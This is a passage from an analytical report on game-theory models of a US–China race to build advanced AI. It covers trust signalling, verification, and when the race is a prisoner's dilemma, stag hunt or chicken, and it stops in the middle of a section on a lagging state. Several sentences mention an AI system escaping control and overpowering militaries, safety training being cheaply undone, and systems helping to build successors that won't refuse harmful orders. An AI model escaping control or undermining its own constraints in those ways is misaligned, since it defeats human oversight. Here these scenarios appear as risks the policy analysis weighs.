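A government can also try to show good faith through its conduct. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The signal has to be risky enough that an untrustworthy state won't imitate it, but not so risky that a trustworthy state won't send it.

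In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes assign payoffs to Kydd's game. Trustworthy and untrustworthy states both get 0 from a joint race and −1 from restraining alone. A trustworthy state gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from racing alone; for an untrustworthy state, these two payoffs are swapped. Trust, written *t*, is the probability a state assigns to its rival being trustworthy. If the states choose only once, a trustworthy state should restrain only if *t* is at least 50%, the belief threshold for these payoffs.

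Suppose *t* is 25%, so that a single round would end in a race. Kydd adds an earlier round with the same choices and with the main round's payoffs multiplied by *α*. Each state sees what the other did in this round before the main one begins. Suppose also that trustworthy rivals show restraint in the early round while untrustworthy ones race, and that each side takes restraint there as proof of good faith.

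A trustworthy state that restrains early expects *t*(2*α* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*α*, and one that races early expects *tα*. An untrustworthy state that restrains early, planning to race later against a rival it has fooled, expects *t*(*α* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*α*. If it races at once it expects 2*tα*. Trustworthy states restrain and untrustworthy ones don't when

2*t* ≤ *α* ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

At 25% trust, the early round must be worth between 50% and 100% as much as the main round. The table gives the expected payoffs for an early round within that range, one below it and one above it.

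| Size of first step (*α*) | Trustworthy state: restrain or race | Untrustworthy state: restrain or race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 or 0.06 | 0.38 or 0.13 | Both kinds restrain, which proves nothing |
| 0.75 | 0.31 or 0.19 | 0.13 or 0.38 | Only the trustworthy state restrains |
| 1.5 | 0.13 or 0.38 | −0.25 or 0.75 | Neither kind restrains |

After a first step of 0.75, a trustworthy state that sees its rival show restraint can raise its trust in that rival from 25% to 100%. This works because betrayal hurts trustworthy and untrustworthy states equally, but when they show restraint, only the untrustworthy state gives up a profitable chance to exploit its rival.

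In Kydd's model, a step of the right size always exists. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that one exists in practice. At 10% trust, the step must be between 0.20 and 0.25, a narrow range for two governments that can only guess at each other's payoffs. Yoder and Haynes found in the laboratory that low initial trust makes reassurance harder than the model predicts.

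A pledge to delay an AI system that isn't ready anyway would prove little, since a state bent on winning could make it too. Even a well-meaning government might not risk a halt of several years. A concession between these extremes could work if the rival could observe it. But in Kydd's model, states enter the main round on equal terms whatever happened before, which may not hold in a race where a few months could matter.

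### Reassuring a rival that expects to lose

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, assumes the opposite, that the United States will win and that China or another rival knows it. They use "restraint" to mean that the winner respects other states' sovereignty, so the United States can keep racing throughout. The United States has to persuade the rival not to start a preventive war.

Patell and Guest reverse a model by the political scientist James Fearon, in which a state tries to prove that it is willing to fight. In their version, the United States tries to prove that it is willing not to fight. Only the United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It first sends a signal, which can vary in size, and the rival sees it and decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

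Suppose a preventive war gives each side a payoff of −5. Exploiting the advantage gives an aggressive United States 20, a restrained one 0, and the rival −100. With neither war nor exploitation, both sides get 0, before any loss from signalling. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of signal, which differ in when the United States takes that loss.

| Signal | When the United States pays | Example | Result with these numbers |
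|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it exploits its advantage | A public pledge that would cost it its reputation if broken | Works if the penalty is at least 20 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops in a crisis | Cannot tell the two types apart |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a base abroad | Cannot tell the two types apart |
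| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Assets that a third party holds | Works if the deposit is at least 20 |

(The examples of sunk and instalment costs come from earlier research on how states show that they will fight.)

Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive United States gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. The aggressive type would accept a loss of up to 25 to win the rival's trust, because it values escaping the war at 5 and the conquest that follows at 20. The restrained type would accept a loss of only up to 5. The aggressive type will therefore match any sunk cost that the restrained type accepts, and instalment costs fail for the same reason. In Kydd's game, an untrustworthy state that cooperates early gives up a chance to gain, but here it only delays the gain.

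Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what even an aggressive United States would do. If exploitation brings a gain of 20 and a loss of at least 20, it isn't worthwhile, so the rival can hold off without knowing which type it faces. These signals could also reveal the type in the special case where an aggressive government would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears the rival will catch up.

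A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments might be unable to punish a state with overwhelming power. A deposit avoids both problems, but a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to an economy transformed by advanced AI. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. An aggressive United States might still try to take them back by force.

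American intentions could also change after the United States gained the advantage, through an election or the temptations of power. Suppose a restrained government might turn into one that exploits its advantage despite the penalty. The rival loses 100 if that happens and 5 if it fights now, so it should hold off only if the chance of this change is 5% or less. Few governments could assure a rival that the risk from their successors is that low.

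These figures assume that the rival is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is very difficult in that case and might require technical breakthroughs as well as a large policy effort. They find it more feasible under what they regard as realistic uncertainty. Their formal model doesn't include this uncertainty, but its effect is easy to calculate. If the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, it sees a 20% chance of a US advantage. It could then tolerate a 25% risk that the United States would exploit that advantage, instead of 5%. And a rival that expects to catch up eventually needs reassurance only until it does.

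Under those conditions, several weak measures might together be enough to correct the rival's mistaken belief. Patell and Guest's list includes regular diplomacy, officials with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty, and instructions to respect it in the documents that define how American AI systems should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and earlier notice of covert action. Some of these steps could backfire, since new rules for secret AI weapons might lead the rival to think that such weapons are close.

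More ambitious proposals would make exploitation physically difficult. The United States could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or set some of its military assets to shut down if it struck first. It could also build AI systems that refuse to help attack other states. No one yet knows how to make such refusals reliable, or how to ensure that a system won't help design a successor that wouldn't refuse.

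Patell and Guest set aside the choice between racing and holding back, but their proposals are relevant to it. If China believed that a victorious United States would leave it alone, its payoff from holding back alone (S) would look less disastrous, and it would need less confidence in American restraint for holding back to be the better choice. A binding penalty for exploiting a lead would also lower the American payoff from racing alone (T), perhaps enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

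### What verification adds

Verification means checking what the rival does, which gives a state evidence that doesn't depend on the rival's word.

In the stag hunt in Matrix 2 with S at −8, a state must be 90% confident that its rival is restraining before it restrains too. If it starts at 50%, and each inspection would catch 80% of hidden racing without ever raising a false alarm, one clean inspection raises its confidence to 83% and a second to 96%, which is enough. The second inspection raises confidence this much only if it is independent of the first. If the rival has a secret data centre that the first inspectors didn't know about, the next team will probably miss it too.

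Patell and Guest describe this problem for AI. A rival would need to know that the systems it can see lack dangerous abilities or will refuse to use them, and that no other advanced systems exist. Proving that there is no hidden system might require intrusive monitoring of computing power across the country. A system could also change after passing inspection, because someone with access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo some kinds of safety training. Inspectors might also learn how to build better systems, which gives both governments a reason to keep them out.

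Imperfect checks can still limit the damage from misplaced trust. If early detection meant a betrayed state lost only a little ground, so that S was −1 instead of −8, the required confidence would fall from 90% to 67%. Early detection also makes cheating less rewarding, because the cheater has less time alone in the lead.

Both governments need to see the findings that would correct a mistaken belief. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a misread act can cause permanent conflict when only one side knows what it saw. A secret intelligence report may therefore do less good than a joint inspection, even if the two are equally accurate.

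In a prisoner's dilemma, an inspection that finds no violations changes nothing by itself, and verification matters only as a basis for penalties. Whichever game applies, an inspection shows only present conduct, so a state that fears a change of government in the rival capital has to keep inspecting.

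## Models that derive the game from the risks and rewards of racing

A state's ranking of the four outcomes determines whether a clean inspection can reassure it or whether inspections matter only as a basis for penalties. Some writers argue for a ranking in prose. Others calculate it from estimates of what the first state to build advanced AI would gain, how bad defeat would be, and how likely a race is to end in disaster. All the models below cover a single round.

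Two comparisons, T against R and P against S, go most of the way to identifying the game.

| | P higher than S | S higher than P |
|---|---|---|
| **T higher than R** | Prisoner's dilemma, or deadlock if P is also higher than R | Chicken |
| **R higher than T** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

(A few other rankings are possible, but plausible inputs don't produce them in these models.)

### Rankings argued in prose

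*A Theory of International AI Coordination* bases each government's ranking of outcomes on how it perceives the balance between advanced AI's potential benefits and harms. Each government chooses whether to comply with a regime that sets and enforces safety standards, which need not involve a pause. A prisoner's dilemma arises as it does in an arms treaty, because a country could gain the upper hand by secretly continuing development while its rival complied, but both would be less safe if neither complied. The essay assumes that each government knows the other's preferences, so it can classify the possible games but can't establish which one a government is in.

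*The Manhattan Trap* goes further and argues for one ranking. Katzke and Futerman examine what else follows from the premises of people who want the United States to race. Those people assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

If both are true, an American project could start a war. A system that gave a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine that power's ability to retaliate. China would then have reason to attack American data centres or chip plants before the system was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could escape this danger if China didn't understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no reason to race. It could also escape if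 the project stayed secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. China might also not attack if it expected to win, but it would be confident of winning only if the race were close, which would leave the United States no spare time for safety work.

Loss of control also becomes more dangerous under these premises. A system that could overpower a great power's military would threaten the state that built it if it escaped. Its abilities would probably have to grow very fast to give one country a decisive lead, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower their own country's institutions, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

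All these dangers lower the payoff from racing alone as well as from racing together, as a stag hunt requires. Katzke and Futerman hold that a non-negligible chance of any of them is enough for both states to prefer that nobody build the system. This conclusion depends on the paper's assumption of defensive realism, the theory that states seek security rather than dominance. A state that cared only about survival would gain nothing from victory that it didn't already have under joint restraint, so even a 1% risk of disaster would make racing alone (T) worse than joint restraint (R). A state that also valued the power that comes with victory might accept that risk. The same premises also make restraint risky, because a state that considers defeat as bad as extinction needs to be highly confident that its rival will hold back too, 90% in the paper's example.

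Babic and Wong, and Martin and Kelly, also argue for cooperation in prose. Such arguments can show that a danger lowers T, but showing that it lowers T below R takes at least rough numbers.

### A shared cost against a better chance of winning

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues depends on four numbers. The first country to build AGI gets *A*. The other country gets a smaller but still positive payoff, *B*, because it can adopt the technology later. If both accelerate or both are cautious, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance is *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose the full amount *c*, which represents the added danger of misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

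The last column below uses *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, which are illustrative numbers rather than RAND's.

| Outcome for a country | Expected payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates (R) | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 |
| It accelerates alone (T) | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 76 − *c* |
| Both accelerate (P) | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 60 − *c* |
| Only the rival accelerates (S) | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 44 − *c* |

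A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second, so the better odds are worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), for which the country pays *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a stag hunt when *c* is the larger. In the example the better odds are worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the crossover point is a cost of 16. If *c* is 10, T is 66, R is 60, P is 50 and S is 34, a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 20, R stays at 60 while T falls to 56, P to 40 and S to 24, a stag hunt.

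P exceeds S by 16 whatever the value of *c*. R exceeds P by *c*, so deadlock is impossible when *c* is positive.

Abraham and colleagues describe their result as a comparison between the benefits of coming first and the risks of acceleration. But accelerating only improves a country's chance of getting those benefits, so a fairly small risk can outweigh it. In the example, coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, yet a shared loss of 17 is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. Even if a country that accelerated alone were certain to win, a shared loss of 40 would be enough.

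Restraint can still be a poor choice past the crossover point. The belief threshold in this model is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*, or 16/*c* in the example. A country that puts the cost at 17 should restrain itself only if it is at least 94% confident that its rival will do the same. The threshold falls to 80% at a cost of 20, 50% at 32, and 10% at 160. Raising the cost estimate from 15 to 17 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt but makes little difference to what a cautious government should do.

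In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues suggest that chicken could arise if the cautious country were more likely to come first and either second place were worth more than first or *c* were negative. Their payoff table doesn't support this if chicken means T > R > S > P. R is higher than P only if *c* is positive, and T is then higher than R only if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is also positive. But that expression equals P − S, so P is higher than S and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

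The game can become chicken if two accelerating countries create more danger than one, an extension that Abraham and colleagues mention but don't model. Suppose the danger lowers each country's payoff by 10 if one country accelerates and by 30 if both do. A country then gets 66 (T) if it alone accelerates, 60 (R) if neither does, 34 (S) if only its rival does and 30 (P) if both do. It would therefore accelerate against a cautious rival but hold back against an accelerating one.

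They also point out that accelerating might cause accidents and a public backlash that slowed the country down, which would raise *x*. The two countries might also disagree about the numbers, although the model gives them the same estimates. (A repeated version adds the returns that each country earns before AGI arrives.)

A prisoner's dilemma doesn't need a disaster, either. Root's sabotage model, which compares outcomes by economic growth, is also one.

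### The risk of disaster at which the game changes

RAND's *c* combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* separates them. If neither state builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. If one builds it, there is a chance *h* that it loses control, and both states get *D*, a large negative number. Otherwise the builder gets *W* and the other state gets *L*. If both try to build it, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system matters, because the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. The payoffs are:

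- R = 0
- T = *hD* + (1 − *h*)*W*
- P = *hD* + (1 − *h*)(*W* + *L*)/2
- S = *hD* + (1 − *h*)*L*

The essay assumes that the winner takes from the loser, so *L* = −*W*. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when T falls to 0, which happens at

*h* = 1 / (1 + |*D*|/*W*).

The crossover point is a 50% risk of disaster if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

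The essay offers this as a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a state that holds back and is beaten to superintelligence can't retaliate afterwards. The essay answers that the crossover point doesn't depend on *L*, because it compares T with R, and in both of those outcomes the rival holds back, so the state doesn't lose to it.

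That is correct, but how bad losing would be still affects whether restraint is wise. Let *W* be 10, *D* be −100 and the risk be 20%, well above the crossover of about 9%. If losing is worth −10, a state should restrain itself when it is at least 40% confident that its rival will do the same. If losing is worth −50, the game is still a stag hunt, but the threshold rises to 67%. Ash's concern is a good reason for a state to demand more assurance, but it doesn't show that the state would break an agreement its rival was keeping.

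The crossover also depends on whose gains count. A reader of the essay objected that a leader might see rapid superintelligence as a chance to avoid dying of old age, which would raise *W* relative to *D*. The author replied that most government leaders don't take this into account, though heads of AI companies might.

The crossover also depends on the value of a joint pause, which the essay sets at 0 because nothing is built. If *W* is 10 and *D* is −100, but each state expects a pause to lead eventually to safe AI worth 5 to it, the crossover falls from about 9% to 4.5%. A state that expected the pause to collapse would value it below 0, which would raise the crossover.

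Above the crossover, a state that races alone makes itself worse off, however much it wants to win. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish player. Grace admits this is hard to get across while developers are visibly racing, and compares it to denying that chess champions are in a tournament while watching them play. But the developers' haste shows only that they think speed benefits them, or that they expect others to race.

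### When a cautious state can still win safely

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also assumes that a state can reduce the danger by being cautious itself. If a state pauses and still wins, its system is safe. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and both states lose *C* if there is a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.

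The model calculates each state's chance of winning from its capabilities, its choice and a measure of technological uncertainty, *σ*. When *σ* is low, a small advantage makes victory much more likely. With equal capabilities and *σ* = 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time instead of 50%. The payoffs are then roughly:

- R = 0.5
- T = 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)
- P = 0.425 − 0.15*C*
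- S = 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15*C*

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Stag hunt, threshold 79% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Stag hunt, threshold 20% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

Under the paper's formulas, the game changes from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt at a *C* of about 1.6, and to harmony at about 8.9. Harmony is possible because a state that pauses still beats a racing rival 18% of the time, so its caution cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If a catastrophe is bad enough, that small reduction is worth more than a better chance of winning. In RAND's model, one country's caution achieves nothing once the other accelerates, so harmony doesn't arise under the model's normal assumptions.

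Greater technological uncertainty and a smaller winner's advantage both favour restraint. The next table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states. With a winner's advantage of 0.7, a state that loses safely still gets 0.3.

| Winner's advantage | *σ* | Prisoner's dilemma if *C* is below | Harmony if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
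| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between these limits the game is a stag hunt. When *σ* is 0.2, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning to only 68%, so the state gains less for the added danger.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* names four "worlds" after their stable outcomes. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, joint racing and a joint pause are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leading state pauses while the lagging state races, which can happen only if the two states' capabilities differ.

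Suppose one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale, where racing adds 0.15. With *σ* = 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it alone races. Under the model's formulas, both states race if *C* is below about 1.4 and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values the outcome is Subversion, in which only the laggard races. The stag hunt disappears because, at any *C* above 1.4, the leader does better by pausing whatever the laggard does. Subversion resembles an equilibrium of chicken, but in chicken either state could be the one that races.

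The model favors restraint by assuming that a joint pause always ends with one state building a safe superintelligence, so that pausing removes all the danger without giving up the prize. If a state that won after pausing still faced a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the odds of winning stayed the same, the point at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7 for equally capable states. The model also assumes that the contest stops once one state has won, although the loser might still build its own system and cause a catastrophe with it.

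### When a second racer adds danger

A second racer adds no danger in RAND's model or in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, and only about three percentage points in the moratorium model for equally capable states. This is why none of them produces chicken with the inputs above. To see what would, let the risk of disaster be *h*₁ if one state races and *h*₂ if both do:

- T = *h*₁*D* + (1 − *h*₁)*W*
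- S = *h*₁*D* + (1 − *h*₁)*L*
- P = *h*₂*D* + (1 − *h*₂)(*W* + *L*)/2

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Throughout, *R* is 0, *W* is 10 and *D* is −100.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Value of losing (*L*) | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | −10 | 4.5 | −5 | −14.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | −10 | −12 | −20 | −28 | Stag hunt |
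| 5% | 20% | −10 | 4.5 | −20 | −14.5 | Chicken |
| 12% | 30% | −10 | −3.2 | −30 | −20.8 | Harmony |
| 2% | 2% | −2 | 7.8 | 1.9 | −4.0 | Deadlock |

In the first row, a state that races alone has a 5% chance of −100 and a 95% chance of 10, for an average of 4.5, which is better than the 0 it would get from joint restraint. If both race, the gains from winning and the losses from losing cancel out on average, and the risk of disaster leaves each with −5. A state that holds back while the other races averages −14.5, so it would do better to race too.

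The chicken row differs from the first only in the risk of a joint race, which is 20%. At that level, joining a rival's race makes disaster so much more likely that a state would rather lose. With *L* at −10, T is higher than R as long as *h*₁ is below 9.1%, and S is higher than P once *h*₂ exceeds 10% + 0.9*h*₁. So if a lone racer runs a 5% risk, the game is chicken only when a joint race carries a risk above 14.5%.

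With these payoffs, the game becomes chicken only if competition itself makes the programmes more dangerous, for instance because each state cuts its safety testing to keep up, or because a close race makes war more likely. Independent risks never produce chicken. If each state's programme had an independent 5% chance of causing disaster, a joint race would carry a risk of 9.75%, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. At 10% each, the risks are large enough to put S above P, but they have already put T below R, so the game is harmony. An author's comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar point, that harmony becomes possible at high risks if a loser's uncontrolled system can also cause disaster.

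Deadlock requires a low risk of disaster and a mild defeat. If losing is worth −2 and winning is worth 10, an even chance of each is worth 4 on average, so a joint race is better than joint restraint if the risk is below 3.8%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a joint race is no better than joint restraint even if the technology is perfectly safe.

The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose American officials estimate it at 5% and Chinese officials at 20%, whether one state races or both do, and *L* is −10. The United States then has the payoffs in the first row and China those in the second. As with the earlier pairing of deadlock and stag hunt, one side's payoffs are enough to make both race. Persuading the Chinese government that AI is dangerous would not stop the race unless the American government came to agree.

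### Relative gains

The case for a prisoner's dilemma is stronger if states care about their position relative to each other, which political scientists call a concern for relative gains. Military power is largely relative, so the United States could gain from having an AI system that China lacks, even if the system had no other benefit.

One can add it to a game by subtracting a fraction of the rival's payoff from each state's own. In the stag hunt in Matrix 2, joint restraint gives each side 3, while racing alone gives the racing side 2 and its rival 0. If each state subtracts half of its rival's payoff, R falls from 3 to 1.5, while T stays at 2 because the rival's payoff is 0. P falls from 1 to 0.5 and S from 0 to −1. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, though the material outcomes are the same. Any fraction above one third has this effect.

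Concern for relative position weakens arguments that rely on the benefits of cooperation. If both countries gained equally from slower, safer development, each would subtract part of its rival's gain from its own. A government that cared only about its relative position would be indifferent between joint restraint and a joint race on equal terms, since neither outcome would put it ahead.

The possibility of disaster weakens the argument, because a disaster leaves no winner. With the illustrative payoffs above, the crossover is at a risk of 9.1% if states ignore relative gains. If a state subtracts half its rival's payoff in every outcome, the crossover rises to 23%. But part of that increase comes from treating the rival's destruction as compensation for the state's own, which few governments would do. If the state compares itself with its rival only when both survive, the crossover rises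 to 13%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* already sets the winner's gain equal to the loser's loss, so adding relative gains to its model could count the same rivalry twice.

States may also race because others bear some of the harm they cause. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes this incentive among companies. AI agents are becoming cheap to use, while people's capacity to check the agents' work remains scarce. A company can therefore profit by deploying systems that nobody has checked, while the whole economy shares the risk. The paper recommends liability rules that would make companies pay for the harm.

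The same incentive appears in RAND's payoffs. The combined prize, *A* + *B*, is the same whoever comes first, so accelerating can only move it from one country to the other. In the example with *c* = 10, a country that accelerates alone gains 6 and its rival loses 26. The first country accelerates because it keeps the gain and bears only half of the added danger. A government can impose liability on its companies, but no court can reliably impose it on two great powers, so they would have to agree on penalties themselves.

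### Why the same estimates can give different games

Two analysts could agree that racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, and that disaster would be five times as bad as victory would be good, but still disagree about which game the contest is if they used different models. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the crossover for a ratio of five at 16.7%, so a 15% risk makes the contest a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* classifies it as a stag hunt with a belief threshold of only 20% when capabilities are equal, the winner takes all, *σ* = 0.1 and *C* = 5.

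The difference comes mostly from what a state gives up by restraining itself. In the first model, nobody builds superintelligence during a joint pause, and a state that breaks the pause can gain a full victory worth 1. In the second, a joint pause gives each state an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5, so breaking it can add at most 0.5. An analyst who thinks a pause only delays the prize will therefore find a stag hunt at lower levels of danger than one who thinks a pause forfeits it.

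A treaty that permanently banned development would require each state to give up any chance of victory. A pause that lasted only until both sides could build safely, and then gave each a fair chance of winning, would require them to give up less and so would be easier to keep.

Whether a state should hold back while its rival races depends on how much danger its own entry would add. If the first racer creates all the danger, as in RAND's model, a state gains nothing by holding back. If a second programme would make both states hurry, letting the rival win may be safer. Two governments could agree on the size of the prize and the risk from a lone programme but disagree about how much danger a second programme adds. One might then hold back when its rival races, while the other would join the race.

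## Models with time, leads and hidden information

The models above treat the contest as a single choice that two states make simultaneously, usually as equals and with full knowledge of the payoffs. Real AI development takes years, one country is usually ahead, and each hides some of what it can do. The models below add these features one or two at a time. In several of them, a state decides how much safety to give up for speed, or how long to wait before deploying a system, rather than simply whether to race or show restraint.

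### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

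A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. (This is less odd than it sounds, since a laboratory can know its budget without knowing how hard the problem is.) If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. But the team had an even chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/2 on average. The gain and the cost balance at

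*s* = *μ* / (2*e*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *n* teams, *n* replaces the 2.

When *e* is more than half of *μ*, the two teams are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. If both maintained full safety, each would still have an even chance of winning and neither would risk a disaster, but each would gain by cutting its own safety slightly. When *e* is less than half of *μ*, neither team gains by being the only one to cut safety, so full safety is stable.

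The table applies the paper's formulas to a few cases and gives the risk of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | *e* | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A larger *μ* makes the race safer because capability matters more and teams gain less by cutting corners on safety. Lower enmity between teams also helps. Extra teams usually add danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely, because a weak team that cut corners is then unlikely to beat a large number of rivals.

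Surprisingly, the race in this model is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close has reason to cut safety precautions to stay ahead.

The model also implies that teams are more careful when a disaster would be worse, because *e* is the harm of losing divided by the harm of a disaster. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a disaster −100. A team is then 20 worse off if it loses than if it wins, and 110 worse off if there is a disaster, so *e* is 20/110, or about 0.18. If *μ* is 0.2 and neither team knows its own or the other's capability, the risk of disaster is 45%. If a disaster is worth −200 instead, *e* falls to 0.095 and both teams choose full safety.

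### What a state learns about its rival

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If a state leads by *k* in performance (capability minus safety), its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, the outcome is a coin toss. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then gains a state a larger chance of victory.

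Revealing capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. If the two states find that they are far apart, the race is not worth much risk to either. If they find that they are close, they may cut safety drastically to get ahead. In one worked case with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. As in the earlier model, ignorance of one's own capability is never more dangerous than private knowledge of it.

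An inspector's report that the rival is holding back can encourage restraint in a stag hunt, but a report that the rival is only weeks behind may discourage it. Asia Society estimates that the best American models are only two to three months ahead. If that is right, both governments know it, and a small lead is enough to win, then knowing how close they are may discourage restraint.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with older races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States thought it was behind and hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, by contrast, everyone could see Sputnik, and the United States sped up a delayed programme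 because it knew it was close behind. South Africa avoided a race by building its nuclear weapons in secret.

These cases illustrate how the model's mechanisms might work, but they don't test the model. The missile example fits poorly. The United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had learned the truth. Building many missiles also doesn't mean building them unsafely.

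The atomic bomb better fits the claim about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when a bomb would be ready. The government then spent heavily to build one quickly, and went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

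The model can also include danger from the loser's system. In the one-shot models above, a state may stay out if a second programme would add enough danger, which produces chicken. Here a state can't stay out, and both take less care because each controls only part of the risk. With *e* at 1 and no information about capabilities, a state that would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 chooses 0.4 if the loser's precautions count for half of the total.

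### When one side is behind

The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state that is behind would give up and when it would take desperate risks. In each period of the model, a state can deploy the most powerful system it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait and learn more. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1.

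A simplified case shows the laggard's reasoning. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, some chance *w* of winning, and otherwise loses. Deploying is better for it when

*e* > 0.1 / (*w* + 0.1).

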